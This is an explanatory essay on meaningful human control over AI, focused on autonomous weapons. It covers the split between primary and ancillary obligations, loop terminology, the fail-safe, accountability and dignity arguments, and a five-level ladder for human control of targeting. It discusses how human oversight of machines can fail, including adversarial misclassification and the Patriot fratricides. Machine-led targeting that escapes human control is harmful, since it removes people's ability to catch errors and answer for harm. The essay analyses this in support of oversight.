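# Meaningful human control of AI: which functions humans must keep, and what training and design must provide

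## What is meaningful human control, and what are primary and ancillary obligations?

Meaningful human control is the requirement that people keep informed and effective control over AI systems whose decisions can seriously affect others. It covers weapons that can select targets, robots that stitch tissue during surgery and software that helps judges decide cases. The idea developed in the debate on autonomous weapons, where campaigners, diplomats and lawyers needed a way to distinguish real control from nominal control. Scholars have since applied it to medicine, driving and the courts.

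Daniele Amoroso of the University of Cagliari and Guglielmo Tamburrini of the University of Naples Federico II divide the duties involved in meaningful human control into two sets. Primary obligations reserve certain functions for people, such as choosing, approving or vetoing a decision. Ancillary obligations, chiefly concerning training and design, enable people to perform those functions knowledgeably. Both sets rest on a narrower notion of machine autonomy than the everyday one.

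### Operational autonomy and the loop

*The Human Control Over Autonomous Robotic Systems* (Amoroso and Tamburrini, 2021) uses an operational definition of autonomy: a system is autonomous at a given task if, once activated, it can carry out that task without further human intervention. Philosophers and lawyers usually mean the capacity to act on one's own intentions, which only self-aware beings have, but the paper sets that meaning aside because nobody can tell whether a machine will ever qualify. Under the operational definition, a thermostat that switches a boiler on and off is autonomous, and so is a robot that performs part of an operation unaided. A system can be autonomous at one task and not at another. For example, a drone may navigate by itself while its crew makes every decision to fire. This is why the usual definition of an autonomous weapon considers only two tasks, selecting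 targets and attacking them without human intervention.

People commonly describe the human's role in such a system by its relation to a "loop", the process that produces a decision. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) gives the standard three categories for weapons. With a human in the loop, a robot can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. With a human on the loop, the robot does both by itself, under an operator who can override it. With the human out of the loop, it acts without any human input or interaction. The terms also apply to other software. A recruiter who approves every rejection that a screening program proposes is in the loop, while one who watches the rejections go out and can reverse them is on the loop.

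A person can be in or on the loop and still do nothing useful there. Human Rights Watch allowed for this from the start by counting a weapon as fully autonomous if a human was nominally on the loop but supervised it so little that the human was in effect out of the loop. Governments also drew the lines differently. For example, Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (HRW and IHRC 2013) pointed out that the term "autonomous weapon system" in a 2012 US Department of Defense directive covers weapons with a human supervisor as well as weapons without one.

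*The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026) argues that the US military should stop judging AI by a human's position relative to the loop. DiNapoli, an army lawyer, traces the vocabulary to a 1965 review for NASA that sorted control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. That distinction was good enough for simple machines but works badly when decisions nest inside other decisions. Adaptive cruise control, for example, adjusts a car's speed to the traffic ahead. If the process is driving the car, the driver who steers and switches the system on is in the loop. If the process is keeping a safe distance, the same driver, taking the same actions, is on the loop. Pilots who direct uncrewed aircraft from their own cockpit raise the same difficulty with higher stakes. One might put such a pilot on the loop, but DiNapoli notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, the former NATO secretary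 general, regards a human who only gives the initial order as out of the loop.

His other main complaint, which matters more here, is that the idea of a loop sets no minimum standard for the quality of human involvement. The three terms are useful for stating when a person acts, but they leave open whether that person's part in the decision is meaningful.

### How the phrase entered the debate

Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works on legal controls over weapons, set out to supply that missing threshold. Its commentary on British policy, *Killer Robots* (2013), made the phrase "meaningful human control" central to the argument. Amoroso and Tamburrini trace an earlier use of the phrase to Adams's *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001) in a footnote to their 2019 report, *What Makes Human Control Over Weapon Systems “Meaningful”?*

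The British government had just told parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control. A 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note, however, described an uncrewed aircraft that searches an area and reports possible targets to a supervisor, and said it would be only a small technical step to let the aircraft fire based on its own sensors. The note said this would be legal if the system properly assessed the rules of war. Article 36 saw that the government's promise, as worded, excluded almost nothing, because a human always sets some parameters of a mission, and so every weapon is under human control in the weakest sense.

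This is why the term includes the word "meaningful", and such control over each individual attack would have three requirements. Operators and planners need adequate information about the target area, why the system has proposed a given object as a target, the aim of the mission, and the weapon's immediate and later effects. A human operator has to start the attack by a positive action. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack have to be accountable for the result.

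Later that year, Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for diplomats, gave an example that has remained part of the debate. A person presses a "fire button" every time a light comes on and has no other information. This person is formally in the loop, because the weapon cannot fire without a human act, but adds only a short delay. Article 36 (2016) bases the requirement for meaningful human control on two premises. The first is that most people find it unacceptable for a machine to apply force with no human control whatsoever. The second, drawn from the earlier example, is that a human who presses the button on a computer's indication, "without cognitive clarity or awareness", does not supply the control required.

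The phrase "meaningful human control" spread fast. Many states welcomed it as a basis for discussion at a United Nations meeting of experts in May 2014, though others wanted further work on it, according to *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (2014), a paper from the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR. Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute its success partly to its plainness, since people can understand it without knowing engineering, and partly to a change of subject. Delegates had been stuck on where automation ends and autonomy begins, and could now discuss how much control people ought to have. Citing the legal scholar Rebecca Crootof among others, Amoroso and Tamburrini also say the phrase has a "constructive ambiguity", meaning it is loose enough for parties who disagree to adopt it together. According to UNIDIR, some took control to mean an operator who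 monitors the system and makes every critical decision, while others thought sound design and reliable functioning would be enough, without a person in the loop for each attack.

Critics called this vague. Article 36 replied that replacing "meaningful" with "appropriate", "effective" or "sufficient" would still leave open which elements of control are necessary, and that the word marked this as a matter for negotiation. UNIDIR added that the law of war already uses terms that no treaty defines, such as "unnecessary suffering". These replies seem to justify using the phrase to open talks. The phrase is less useful to an engineer or a supervising officer, who has to know what to build or do, and Amoroso and Tamburrini concede that international agreement on the requirement does not extend to its content.

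Little in the idea of meaningful human control tied it to weapons. *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a 2016 briefing that Roff wrote with Richard Moyes of Article 36, starts with human control over technology in general and then turns to force. On that general account, people control a technology better if it is predictable, reliable and transparent, if its users have accurate information about their aim and the setting, if someone can act and intervene in time, and if someone is accountable. Each of these conditions can apply to a car or a diagnostic program as well as a weapon. By 2025, the phrase covered self-driving cars, medical diagnosis and software for courts in Liu and Xu's *Human-controllable AI*. That paper's introduction credits the concept to the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, who published an influential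 theory of it in 2018, but the paper later dates the term, correctly, to Article 36's 2013 paper.

### What the three words can mean

As the phrase came into wider use, people interpreted it in more ways. UNIDIR had already asked for work on what "meaningful", "human" and "control" each mean, and later philosophical work, which Liu and Xu summarise, analyses the phrase word by word.

"Meaningful" most naturally qualifies "control". In this sense, which the fire-button example illustrates, the person must have enough time, information and power to exercise real control. But the word can also qualify "human". An alert and conscientious accountant with full authority to overrule a program that reads chest X-rays would still not provide meaningful human control, because an accountant cannot recognise a wrong reading. On a third interpretation, people should keep control over whatever is meaningful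 in human life. Someone who holds this view may object to software that ranks job candidates by opaque criteria, even if its rankings are consistent, because they believe people should decide for themselves what makes a good candidate.

The "human" in meaningful human control usually means the operator. But designers decide much of what a system can do before any operator sees it, and governments decide whether anyone may use it in a given setting. The term can also include the people a system affects. A pedestrian at a crossing can make eye contact with a human driver and adjust, but if she can't tell whether a driverless car has detected her, she loses some control over her own safety. "Human" may even describe a manner of control rather than a person. A system that responded to moral reasons as a person would might then count as being under human control even when nobody is acting. Some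 theories of control accept this possibility and others reject it.

People can control a system's output, most obviously, but also the data developers train it on, the inputs it receives in use, or the range of settings in which it runs. Weapons specialists have also used the term for control over different things. Article 36 had asked for control over individual attacks, while UNIDIR found others using "meaningful human control", without that addition, to mean control over weapon systems as such or over their critical functions. The difference matters because a state could approve a weapon as controllable in general and still let it make a series of attacks that no person has considered individually.

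### The two kinds of obligation

Amoroso and Tamburrini are fairly clear about which of these readings they choose. They focus mainly on the quality of control, the person who operates or relies on the system, and what the system decides or does. They include designers and trainers because both have obligations to that person.

Amoroso and Tamburrini distinguish primary from ancillary obligations in the concluding remarks of the 2021 chapter. They define primary obligations as those that cover the control functions people must carry out themselves, along with the privileges and duties attached, and that "no machine should ever be entrusted with". The purpose of the ancillary ones, such as those on training and design, is to let humans and machines work together in a way that keeps people well enough informed to meet the primary ones. For example, a judge's duty to decide on someone's liberty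 would be primary. Teaching the judge where the software tends to fail, and building the software so that it can explain its suggestions, would be ancillary.

They state this division only for "judicial artificial agents" (AI systems used in courts), so applying it to AI in general extends their text. The extension is small. In the same passage they give humans a threefold role (preventing errors, carrying responsibility and acting as the moral agent) toward any artificial system in a legally and ethically sensitive domain, and they reach their conclusions about courts by first considering weapons and surgical robots. More importantly, both parts of the division already appear under other names in the 2019 weapons report, where Amoroso and Tamburrini discuss training and design under "the quality of human involvement" and the decisions kept for people under "exclusive control privileges".

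Meaningful human control requires both primary and ancillary obligations. The person at the fire button has a reserved function and nothing else, with full power to start or withhold the attack but no grounds for choosing either. An air-defence officer with excellent training and a clear display might see that the system has mistaken an airliner for a missile, and understand why, but have neither a switch nor the authority to stop it. Article 36 makes a related argument that the law of war requires a human judgement about each attack, and that people need some form of control to act on that judgement. Liu and Xu, writing about AI in general, also ask that people understand how a system reaches its decisions and have means of intervention that work.

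The two cases do not match the two obligations exactly. The officer may be powerless because the rules reserve no decision for a human, which is a failure of a primary obligation. But the rules may give the officer a veto that the manufacturer never built a way to use, in which case the fault lies in the design. Ancillary obligations therefore cover the means to act as well as the knowledge needed. They also fall on different people. In the treaty that Amoroso and Tamburrini sketch for weapons, states would have to train commanders and users, while those who develop and test a system would have to make it understandable to its operators.

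They regard the reserved functions as the more critical of the two. Training and design are no "panacea", in their word, because a weapon that selects and attacks targets on its own leaves no decision to a person, even if it is perfectly intelligible. It is harder to settle exactly which functions the law should reserve. The 2021 definition sounds absolute, yet Amoroso and Tamburrini also hold that what controllers must do depends on the task, the setting and the way the system works, and in some uses they would leave the human little more than a power of veto. So "no machine should ever" has to mean that a person keeps some function in each kind of use, and that somebody must first decide which function that is, since no fixed list can cover all AI.

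## Why should some functions be reserved for humans?

Amoroso and Tamburrini draw on the law and ethics of war to identify three roles for human controllers. As a fail-safe actor, the controller prevents or corrects machine errors before they do serious harm. As an accountability attractor, the controller has enough control that others can justly hold them responsible for the outcome. As a moral agency enactor, the controller ensures that a moral agent, and not a machine, takes decisions that gravely affect people. They want human control to fulfil all three roles in every use of a weapon. But each role rests on a separate argument, and someone could accept one while rejecting the other two.

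### Errors that a person would notice

All weapons and soldiers sometimes fail, so the fail-safe argument starts from the narrower premise that machines make some mistakes a competent person would easily notice. Amoroso and Tamburrini take their examples from adversarial testing, in which researchers give a system inputs designed to mislead it. In such tests, image-recognition systems mistook school buses for ostriches and turtles for rifles. Amoroso and Tamburrini attribute these errors to a "semantic gap", meaning that machines do not perceive the world as people do and so make different mistakes. The argument's other premise is that the law requires armies to take all feasible precautions to protect civilians. If a person in the right position could catch some of a machine's worst errors, it is doubtful that an army may leave that person out.

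Miller (2025) gives a further reason to expect such errors. A machine cannot recognise innocence or surrender as such, so its programmers have to substitute physical signs. They might tell it to fire only at armed, two-legged figures in light blue uniforms with nobody else nearby. Miller doubts that any such signs will match the moral distinction reliably. The philosopher Robert Sparrow describes similar cases. In some places men carry guns as a matter of honour and take no part in the fighting, and a badly wounded soldier lying alone can look much like one waiting in ambush. Sparrow thought in 2016 that a computer would need human-level intelligence to tell such people apart. Predictions about what computers can't do have a poor record, so the fail-safe argument is more secure if it relies only on the claim that people and machines err differently.

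The roboticist Ronald Arkin thinks machines may do better than humans in this comparison. A robot can hold its fire until it is more certain of a target, because it has no life to protect. It is never frightened or angry, and in time it may have better sensors than a soldier and combine their information faster. Arkin also cites the attitudes and behaviour of American soldiers in Iraq as evidence that people are quite bad at obeying the laws of war. He admitted that engineers must first solve "daunting problems", above all in telling targets from civilians. But if they do, keeping the human may lead to more deaths. *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (Filler, 2026) argues that a commander who refuses AI that could reasonably have reduced civilian harm may have "dirty hands", the guilt that leaders incur even when they use violence to prevent something worse.

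Critics reply partly by disputing the benchmark. In *Filling the Empty Box*, an essay for the European Society of International Law, Amoroso and Tamburrini compare the machine with a competent and conscientious soldier, a higher standard than the average soldier. Sparrow goes further, saying that the standard for sparing civilians is perfection. An army that negligently kills two civilians for every ten combatants can't excuse itself by pointing out that other armies kill three. This seems right about negligence, but it is less helpful to a commander who must send either soldiers or machines and knows that both will kill some civilians by honest mistake.

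Amoroso and Tamburrini's better reply is that a machine can be superior overall and still do worse than a person in particular situations. A human and a machine together might then do better than either alone. Whether they do depends on how many errors people catch, which experiments must determine, and on how the system is designed. Some engineers have proposed that a weapon should contact a human whenever it meets a case it can't resolve. Sparrow objects that if we can't trust a machine's judgement, we can't trust it to recognize when that judgement is unreliable. A system that confidently classifies a turtle as a rifle will not contact anyone. The human fail-safe actor must therefore be able to intervene without waiting for the machine to ask.

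### Who answers for the harm

Himmelreich (2019), in *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, describes the kind of case that motivates the second argument. A commander orders an autonomous drone to patrol a region and attack legitimate targets. The drone mistakes a column of enemy soldiers for legitimate targets and bombs them, although they have signalled that they want to surrender. If a human controller had decided to bomb them, that controller would probably be responsible, but without one it is hard to say who is.

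This would be a responsibility gap, which Himmelreich defines as a case where an agent that can't bear responsibility does something, nobody else is responsible for it, and a human who had done the same thing would have been responsible.

The argument that autonomous weapons create such gaps works by ruling out each party who might be convicted. To convict someone of a war crime, a court normally has to find intent or knowledge, and the machine has neither. Miller compares its internal states to those of the immune system, which responds to what it detects without meaning anything by it. The commander did not intend to kill surrendering soldiers and may have had no way of knowing that the drone would do so. The manufacturer, the programmers and the officials who reviewed the weapon can each plead that they had a limited part in the decision, or that nobody can test a weapon against every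 possible battlefield. Amoroso and Tamburrini conclude that an act equivalent to a war crime could leave no one to convict. The state could still compensate the victims, but Amoroso and Tamburrini do not regard this as a substitute, because convicting an individual publicly declares that the act was wrong.

Himmelreich disputes the claim that the commander lacks control. He offers a definition that he calls "robust tracking control". A person controls whether an outcome occurs if:

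1. there is an order that the person can give;
2. if they gave it, the outcome would follow in all relevantly similar situations; and
3. if they did not give it, the outcome would not occur in any of those situations.

"Tracking" here means the outcome depends on the order. (A different theory of control uses the same word for a system's responsiveness to human reasons.) "Robust" means the link holds across similar situations, so a lucky result does not count.

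A commander who tells a reliable weapon to bomb a certain compound at a certain time meets all three conditions. A commander who sends a drone on patrol does not control which target it bombs, since in a slightly different situation it might have chosen another target or none. But Himmelreich argues that she does control a broader outcome, in which the drone goes out and bombs either some target or no target. This control is substantial, even though a target is always either bombed or not, because the outcome includes the drone's deployment. By deciding whether to deploy it, the commander decides whether the people in that region are exposed to the risk.

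He thinks control over the risk is enough, and supports this with two comparisons. In the first, a killer operates a machine that randomly kills one of two captives. The killer can't control which one dies, but is plainly responsible. In the second, the head of a mountain rescue team sends rangers to save an injured climber, knowing the attempt is dangerous, and both the climber and a ranger die. She may have done nothing blameworthy, but others can still ask her to justify the decision, and she may owe an apology.

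These cases show that a person can be responsible for taking a risk without controlling exactly how it turns out, but they don't settle the legal question. Himmelreich is writing about moral responsibility and sets aside what the commander has to know, and a duty to explain oneself is much less than guilt of a war crime.

Amoroso and Tamburrini use his definition for the opposite purpose. A commander can claim robust tracking control only if she is confident that the battlefield resembles her picture of it. The Harpy NG, an Israeli weapon, can circle over an area for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars to attack. In that time, the enemy may move a radar next to a school. The commander's claim to control weakens the longer the weapon searches and the more the area changes.

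Burri (2018), in *What Is the Moral Problem with Killer Robots?*, replies that a conscientious commander would use these weapons only where she can identify conditions sufficient to make the harm permissible. If she uses one elsewhere, she is responsible for what follows. Similarly, Burri argues that a programmer who hides the fact that his software is dangerously unpredictable has been reckless, and is responsible even for harm he could not have foreseen in detail. Arandjelović, in *A Case for 'Killer Robots'*, objects that the programmer example avoids the problem, because a programmer who knows about the danger can foresee harm in the sense that matters. The objection seems fair, but it does not affect Burri's argument about the commander.

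Amoroso and Tamburrini answer that the care Burri's commander takes depends on forecasting what the weapon will do, which nobody can do in a crowded and changing setting. But she would not use the weapon in such a setting, so the two sides restrict many of the same uses. They still disagree about harm that follows a careful and reasonable deployment, but it is not obvious that this harm reveals a responsibility gap. A human soldier who made an honest and reasonable mistake about a surrender would not normally be guilty of a war crime either, so Himmelreich's third condition would fail.

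The argument so far has looked for one guilty person, but Miller looks for several. He describes a drone strike in which a soldier on the ground reports a man who seems to be burying a bomb, analysts study close-up video and confirm the report, a commander gives the order, and an operator fires. They do different things for a shared end that none of them could achieve alone. On Miller's account, each is responsible for their own contribution and, jointly with the others, for the man's death. He calls this collective responsibility. It belongs to the individuals and does not require the group to have a mind of its own.

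Institutions can use this to close gaps in advance. An army can write duties into the roles of analyst, operator and commander, creating responsibilities that nobody had before. Miller would also consider criminal liability for a whole unit, with heavier punishment for its commanders. He does not think a system's ability to learn makes control impossible, because unpredictability comes in degrees. The army can stop the weapon from learning during a mission, limit its range and firepower, and keep it to places that civilians have left.

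The difficulty is that an institution can make almost anyone liable in this way. Defense One's *Do Killer Robots Violate Human Rights?* (2015) raised the possibility of simply assigning a responsible party, but noted that this might be unfair to the person chosen. Miller partly avoids the problem by considering what people in each role can do. If an attack comes too fast for an operator to make an informed decision about whether to override the weapon, he places responsibility on the commanders who chose to deploy it. This indicates that the accountability argument requires someone who understands the weapon and the setting to decide whether to use it there, but does not always require a person to approve each target.

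### Whether anyone decides

Many people would object to letting a weapon choose whom to kill even if it never mistook its target and a commander was ready to answer for its use. Sparrow tries to explain this objection using the philosopher Thomas Nagel's view that whatever we do to people intentionally, even in war, we must do to them as persons. A soldier who shoots at an enemy fighter and holds fire on a civilian has recognised something about each of them. When an autonomous weapon selects the target, Sparrow says, this relationship is missing, and in a fundamental sense "there is no one who decides" whether the target should live or die. Amoroso and Tamburrini base the moral agency role on this argument and extend it from decisions about life to decisions about people's physical integrity and property.

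Burri answers that a robot whose algorithms lead it to attack an enemy combatant is not being disrespectful, just as a lion that hunts its prey is not being inconsiderate. Amoroso and Tamburrini reply that this reduces a decision about someone's life to a check on whether he is a legitimate target. A soldier can establish that an enemy is a lawful target and still have to consider whether to kill him.

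The analogy is also weak because it shows that the lion is blameless, while the complaint is about the people who send the robot. Someone who released a lion into a crowd would hardly be excused because the lion intended no disrespect.

But Sparrow recognises that if the people who send the robot are the ones to judge, perhaps they supply the missing relationship. An officer who fires a cruise missile at a point 1,000 kilometres away probably doesn't know who will die, and armies accept cruise missiles. Sparrow therefore appeals to convention, arguing that what counts as respect depends partly on shared understandings. Mutilating a corpse, for example, causes it no suffering, but it is a war crime because it shows contempt for the person's humanity. He cites a survey that found strong public hostility to killer robots, and concludes that most people see sending a robot to kill as disrespectful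 too.

This version is more vulnerable. *Robots and Respect* (2016), a reply to Sparrow, calls the supposed difference between autonomous weapons and accepted ones illusory. Kahn (2022), in *Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity*, grants that public attitudes provide some reason for action but considers it fairly weak. *Human Dignity and Autonomous Robotics* suggests that if autonomous weapons killed more precisely and quickly, dignity might even favour them.

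Battaglia (2026), in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems*, defends reserving some functions for humans without relying on opinion surveys. She argues that responsibility is a practice in which people demand reasons from one another and give them, and that a machine, however advanced, can't take part in it and so should not have authority over life and death. One could object that the commander can take part, since she can give her reasons for launching the weapon. But she may be unable to say why it killed one man and spared the man beside him. An officer who fires a cruise missile can at least say that the man was in the building she had decided to destroy. Someone who lays a landmine can't explain why it killed one person rather than another either, which may count in favour of Battaglia's argument, since many states have agreed to ban anti-personnel mines.

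The dignity argument is probably strongest as the claim that somebody should have considered the particular person or place. Even Burri accepts part of it. In a passage Arandjelović quotes, she says that when a soldier fighting for a just cause faces very little risk, the morally best killing of an enemy is one in which the soldier feels the weight of the decision. Arandjelović doubts that soldiers often kill for the right reasons, and he regards respect for life as a leftover from theology. His doubt about soldiers' reasons is a fair warning against comparing machines with an ideal soldier. But it shows only that people often make such decisions badly, and someone can accept this and still believe that a person must decide.

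### If machines come to outperform people

The Strategy Bridge's *The Awkwardness of the Dignity Objection to Autonomous Weapons* (2018) reported that opponents of these weapons were relying more on objections that do not depend on what the technology can do, because it was easy to imagine a machine staying within the law in some settings, such as defending a ship against aircraft. A useful test of each argument is therefore to suppose that machines become better than people at the whole task and ask what remains of the argument.

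The fail-safe argument changes most. What matters is whether the machine does better with a human supervisor than without one, and some simple arithmetic shows how this depends on the machine's error rate. Let *e* be the share of cases that the machine gets wrong, *c* the share of those errors that the supervisor catches, and *f* the share of the machine's correct decisions that she wrongly reverses. She removes errors in *ec* of all cases and adds errors in (1 − *e*)*f* of them. So she reduces the total only if

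*ec* > (1 − *e*)*f*.

If a machine makes one error in 100 decisions and a human supervisor catches half of its errors, she prevents more errors than she causes as long as she wrongly reverses fewer than about one correct decision in 200. If the machine improves to one error in 1,000 and she still catches half, the limit falls to about one in 2,000, so she can begin to cause more errors than she prevents even if she is as good at her job as before.

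This treats all errors as equally bad, which they rarely are. Wrongly calling off an attack usually does less damage than wrongly bombing a bus, so an overcautious supervisor may still be worth having. But in missile defence, a mistaken veto could lead to many deaths. *Reliability Standards for Autonomous Weapons* also warns against directly comparing a machine's reliability with a person's, because a system's reliability depends on who uses it and where. A machine that outperforms people on average may therefore still need a fail-safe actor in some settings, but whether it does is an empirical question.

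Better performance reduces the number of wrongful deaths, but under the accountability argument someone may still have to answer for each one that remains. Whether this requires a human near the decision depends on how the law assigns responsibility. If the law holds a system's owner liable without proof of fault, victims have a defendant even when nobody supervises each action. If it requires intent or knowledge, as international criminal law does, somebody must have had enough control and understanding to meet that standard. Legal scholars have begun to look for doctrines that would fill the gap when nobody does, and IEET's *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* discusses Neha Jain's survey of the options. Some philosophers think responsibility is the wrong test. Simpson and Müller (2015), in *Just War and Robots' Killings*, defend the use of killer robots and argue that the crucial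 moral question is whether they redistribute risk fairly.

Performance could still matter under existing law if the machine also became more predictable. A commander who can forecast what a weapon will do has robust tracking control over more specific outcomes and can less easily plead ignorance. But a very accurate system can still fail in ways that nobody can anticipate, and its good record then does not help determine who is responsible.

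The dignity argument does not depend on how well machines perform or on the rules of liability. If a human must decide whether a person is harmed, a perfect machine violates that requirement as much as a poor one. Those who reject the argument have to challenge its premise, as Heller (2023) does in *The Concept of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* when he disputes the objection that killer robots are unacceptable because they are not human. However, Sparrow's appeal to convention would lose its force if the public became used to autonomous weapons. *Robots and Respect* also suggests that, where sending soldiers would be permissible, sending machines that would kill fewer civilians is compatible with respect. If so, performance does matter to dignity, and the disagreement is about whether respect depends only on how we decide about people or also on how many of them we spare.

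The case for reserving functions for humans is therefore more secure for some functions than for others. It is least secure for routine checks on individual machine decisions, because it rests mainly on the fail-safe argument there. For example, Amoroso and Tamburrini would accept a bare power of veto only for weapons that defend against objects such as incoming shells and missiles. Using these weapons involves no decision to kill a person, so the dignity argument adds little. If vetoes in such a system came to do more harm than good, the case for keeping them would depend on whether the law needed an operator to hold responsible.

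The decision to deploy a system in a given setting is more securely reserved for humans, because the accountability argument supports reserving it for as long as the law requires a person with knowledge. The decision to harm a particular person is the most securely reserved, if one accepts the dignity argument. The same reasoning can apply outside war. A robot that stitches better than any surgeon may not need anyone to approve each stitch, but its skill is no reason to let it decide when to end a patient's life support.

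### One person or several

The philosopher Jovana Davidovic complains that people who call for meaningful human control seldom state its purpose. She distinguishes five purposes. The first three are safety, responsibility and dignity, which correspond closely to Amoroso and Tamburrini's three roles. The fourth is to let the people affected by a system understand it well enough to consent or object, as when a prisoner challenges the risk score used in a parole decision. The fifth is to maintain trust in an institution, for which the mere appearance of control may sometimes be enough. Amoroso and Tamburrini could not accept the fifth as meaningful control, since they want to rule out control that is only nominal. But the lack of the fourth is a gap in their scheme, because none of their three roles gives control to the people a system affects.

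Davidovic wants designers and institutions to state the purpose of human control first because it determines where the human belongs and what that person has to know. If the purpose is safety, they should place the human wherever tests show the greatest benefit, which may be at deployment or nowhere. If it is responsibility, they have more freedom, and even a somewhat arbitrary assignment can work as long as it is clear. If it is dignity, most accounts require a human as the last link before a death. A user concerned only with safety may only need to know when to distrust the system, while someone who will bear responsibility needs enough explanation to form a justified belief about what it will do.

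One human can probably fill all three roles at once in a slow, planned attack on a single target. An officer with good information, several hours and full authority can check the machine's work, consider the people at risk and answer for the decision. With less time, filling one role makes it harder to fill the others. An officer who has to consider each target carefully can't also watch a dozen screens for malfunctions. An operator who can stop a weapon within seconds may be an effective fail-safe but have no time to make any judgement about the person it is about to kill, and it would be unjust to hold that operator responsible for the whole attack.

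Amoroso and Tamburrini require human control to fulfil all three roles, but one person need not fill them all. They could be divided among a drone crew like the one Miller describes. The analysts are best placed to act as the fail-safe, and Miller insists that their findings should be independent, even though a commander will confirm and act on them. They also have to avoid relying too heavily on the AI's choice of targets. The commander, who gives the order, can fill the other two roles, provided she has time to consider the target and the authority to refuse. The risk is that each member of the crew will assume someone else has made the real decision. Joint responsibility gives them all a reason to avoid this, but only if the institution has told them beforehand which part of the decision is theirs.

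## How much human control does each use require?

An officer who accepts that people should catch a machine's errors, answer for the harm it does and decide whom it attacks may still not know how much control to keep over a particular weapon in a particular place. To apply the general principle to particular cases, Amoroso and Tamburrini rank the ways a person and a program can share the work of selecting and attacking targets, then propose if-then rules that assign each use of a weapon to one of those ranks.

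### The weapons ladder

The ranking is a ladder of five levels, which they adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey.

| Level | What the program does | What the human does | Reserved function |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Selects no targets | Engages with and selects the target, and starts the attack | Choosing |
| L2 | Suggests alternative targets | Chooses which to attack | Choosing among suggestions |
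| L3 | Selects targets | Must approve them before the attack | Approving |
| L4 | Selects and attacks targets | Supervises, and can override the program and abort the attack | Vetoing |
| L5 | Selects and attacks targets from the mission goals | Sets the goals at planning or activation | None after activation |

A missile may have one mode at L1 and another at L5, so the ladder classifies uses of a weapon and not the weapon itself.

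Human control decreases with each level, but the step from L3 to L4 probably matters most. If the operator is distracted or unsure and does nothing, the attack does not happen at L3 but goes ahead at L4. Sharkey (2018), in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*, argues that letting attacks go ahead by default undermines presumptions in the law of war that protect civilians, such as the rule that soldiers who doubt whether someone is a civilian must treat that person as one.

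Sharkey is stricter than Amoroso and Tamburrini. At his first level, which he calls the ideal, a commander is fully aware of the target area at the time of the attack, has time to deliberate and can quickly suspend it. He would accept L2 if operators weigh the options, though he warns that they may just take the top item on a ranked list. He rejects the other three levels for every weapon. His evidence against L3 is an experiment by M. L. Cummings with software for directing Tomahawk missiles in flight. When the computer's recommendations were wrong, operators who only had to approve them became significantly less accurate.

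Amoroso and Tamburrini accept approval and veto in limited circumstances. They also reword L4, changing Sharkey's operator with "restricted time to veto" to a supervisor who can override the program. This removes the time limit from the definition, but the operator of a fast weapon still has only seconds to intervene.

### Bridge rules and the default

A bridge rule connects the ethical and legal principles to a specific use. Its then-part names a level on the weapons ladder. Its if-part describes the use by three kinds of property:

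- What the weapon is for. This covers whether the mission is defensive or offensive, and whether the targets are people, occupied vehicles and buildings, or unoccupied objects. It also covers whether targeting is deliberate, meaning that planners already know the target exists and where it is, or dynamic, meaning that the weapon pursues targets of opportunity.
- Where it operates. What matters here is how much the surroundings may change, whether civilians or friendly forces may be present, and whether the enemy has autonomous systems of its own.
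- How it works. Some abilities make a weapon harder to predict and control, such as loitering (circling an area in search of targets), learning its behaviour from data, or coordinating with others in a swarm.

For example, if a system is used only to defend against objects and operates in a sufficiently structured setting, a rule might require human operators to supervise its choice of targets and be able to override it (L4).

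If no rule covers a use, a human has to choose the target at L1 or L2 by default, and only an international agreement can create an exception. Amoroso and Tamburrini suggest that L3 might be enough for deliberate targeting, since planners have already chosen the target and the operator only has to confirm that nothing has happened to make the attack unlawful. L3 might also be enough for attacks on people or crewed vehicles on the high seas or in a desert, if no civilians are there, because the operator can still check whether an enemy has surrendered or is too badly wounded to fight. If a weapon can loiter, learn or swarm, the requirement should always move back towards L1 and L2. Amoroso and Tamburrini rule out L5 unless the limits on time and space are so tight that every targeting decision is reliably traceable to a human.

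Their exception for L4 has narrowed. In 2019 they accepted a bare veto for weapons with "exclusively defensive functions", such as systems that protect occupied sites from shells and rockets. By 2021 they accepted it only for defence against objects. A gun that guards a border is defensive, so the 2019 wording would let it fire at an intruder under mere supervision, although the same report required a human to approve attacks on people. The 2021 wording removes this conflict. It also fits the moral agency argument better, since it does not allow someone to die merely because a supervisor failed to object.

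### Four weapons

Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets and shells, is the easiest case. Its mission is defensive and its targets are unoccupied objects. If its surroundings are also structured enough, it satisfies the rule above. Once states agreed to that exception, its operators would only need to supervise it and keep a veto.

This veto may offer less protection than it seems to. Amoroso and Tamburrini acknowledge that some defensive systems have to respond faster than a person can, and suggest displays that colour each incoming object by its similarity to known projectiles. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2015), a report by the Dutch government's Advisory Council on International Affairs (AIV), describes the same difficulty with comparable systems, the ship-mounted Goalkeeper and the Patriot. Their controllers may be too late to prevent a wrong engagement but can shut the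 system down after one, so the veto protects better against a second mistake than against the first.

The what-properties also describe only a system's intended targets. During the Iraq war, Patriot missiles shot down a British Tornado and an American F/A-18, killing three airmen. Sharkey blames the requirement that operators veto attacks quickly. The where-properties therefore matter even for a purely defensive weapon. Iron Dome, for example, may not be in a structured setting when it operates under a busy flight path.

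The Harpy NG, the Israeli weapon that circles for hours in search of enemy radars, also attacks objects, but its mission is offensive. Its operator knows the area and the type of target but not which radar it will attack, so the targeting is dynamic. The area may change while the weapon circles, and loitering itself raises the required level of human control. None of the suggested exceptions fits, so the default requirement applies.

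The weapon AIV describes can't comply, because nobody can stop its attack after activation. To comply, it would need a link through which an operator could examine the radars it found and choose one. If it found only one, the operator would have nothing to choose between, and L2 would look much like L3. The default would then have to mean that the operator investigates the site herself instead of accepting the suggestion.

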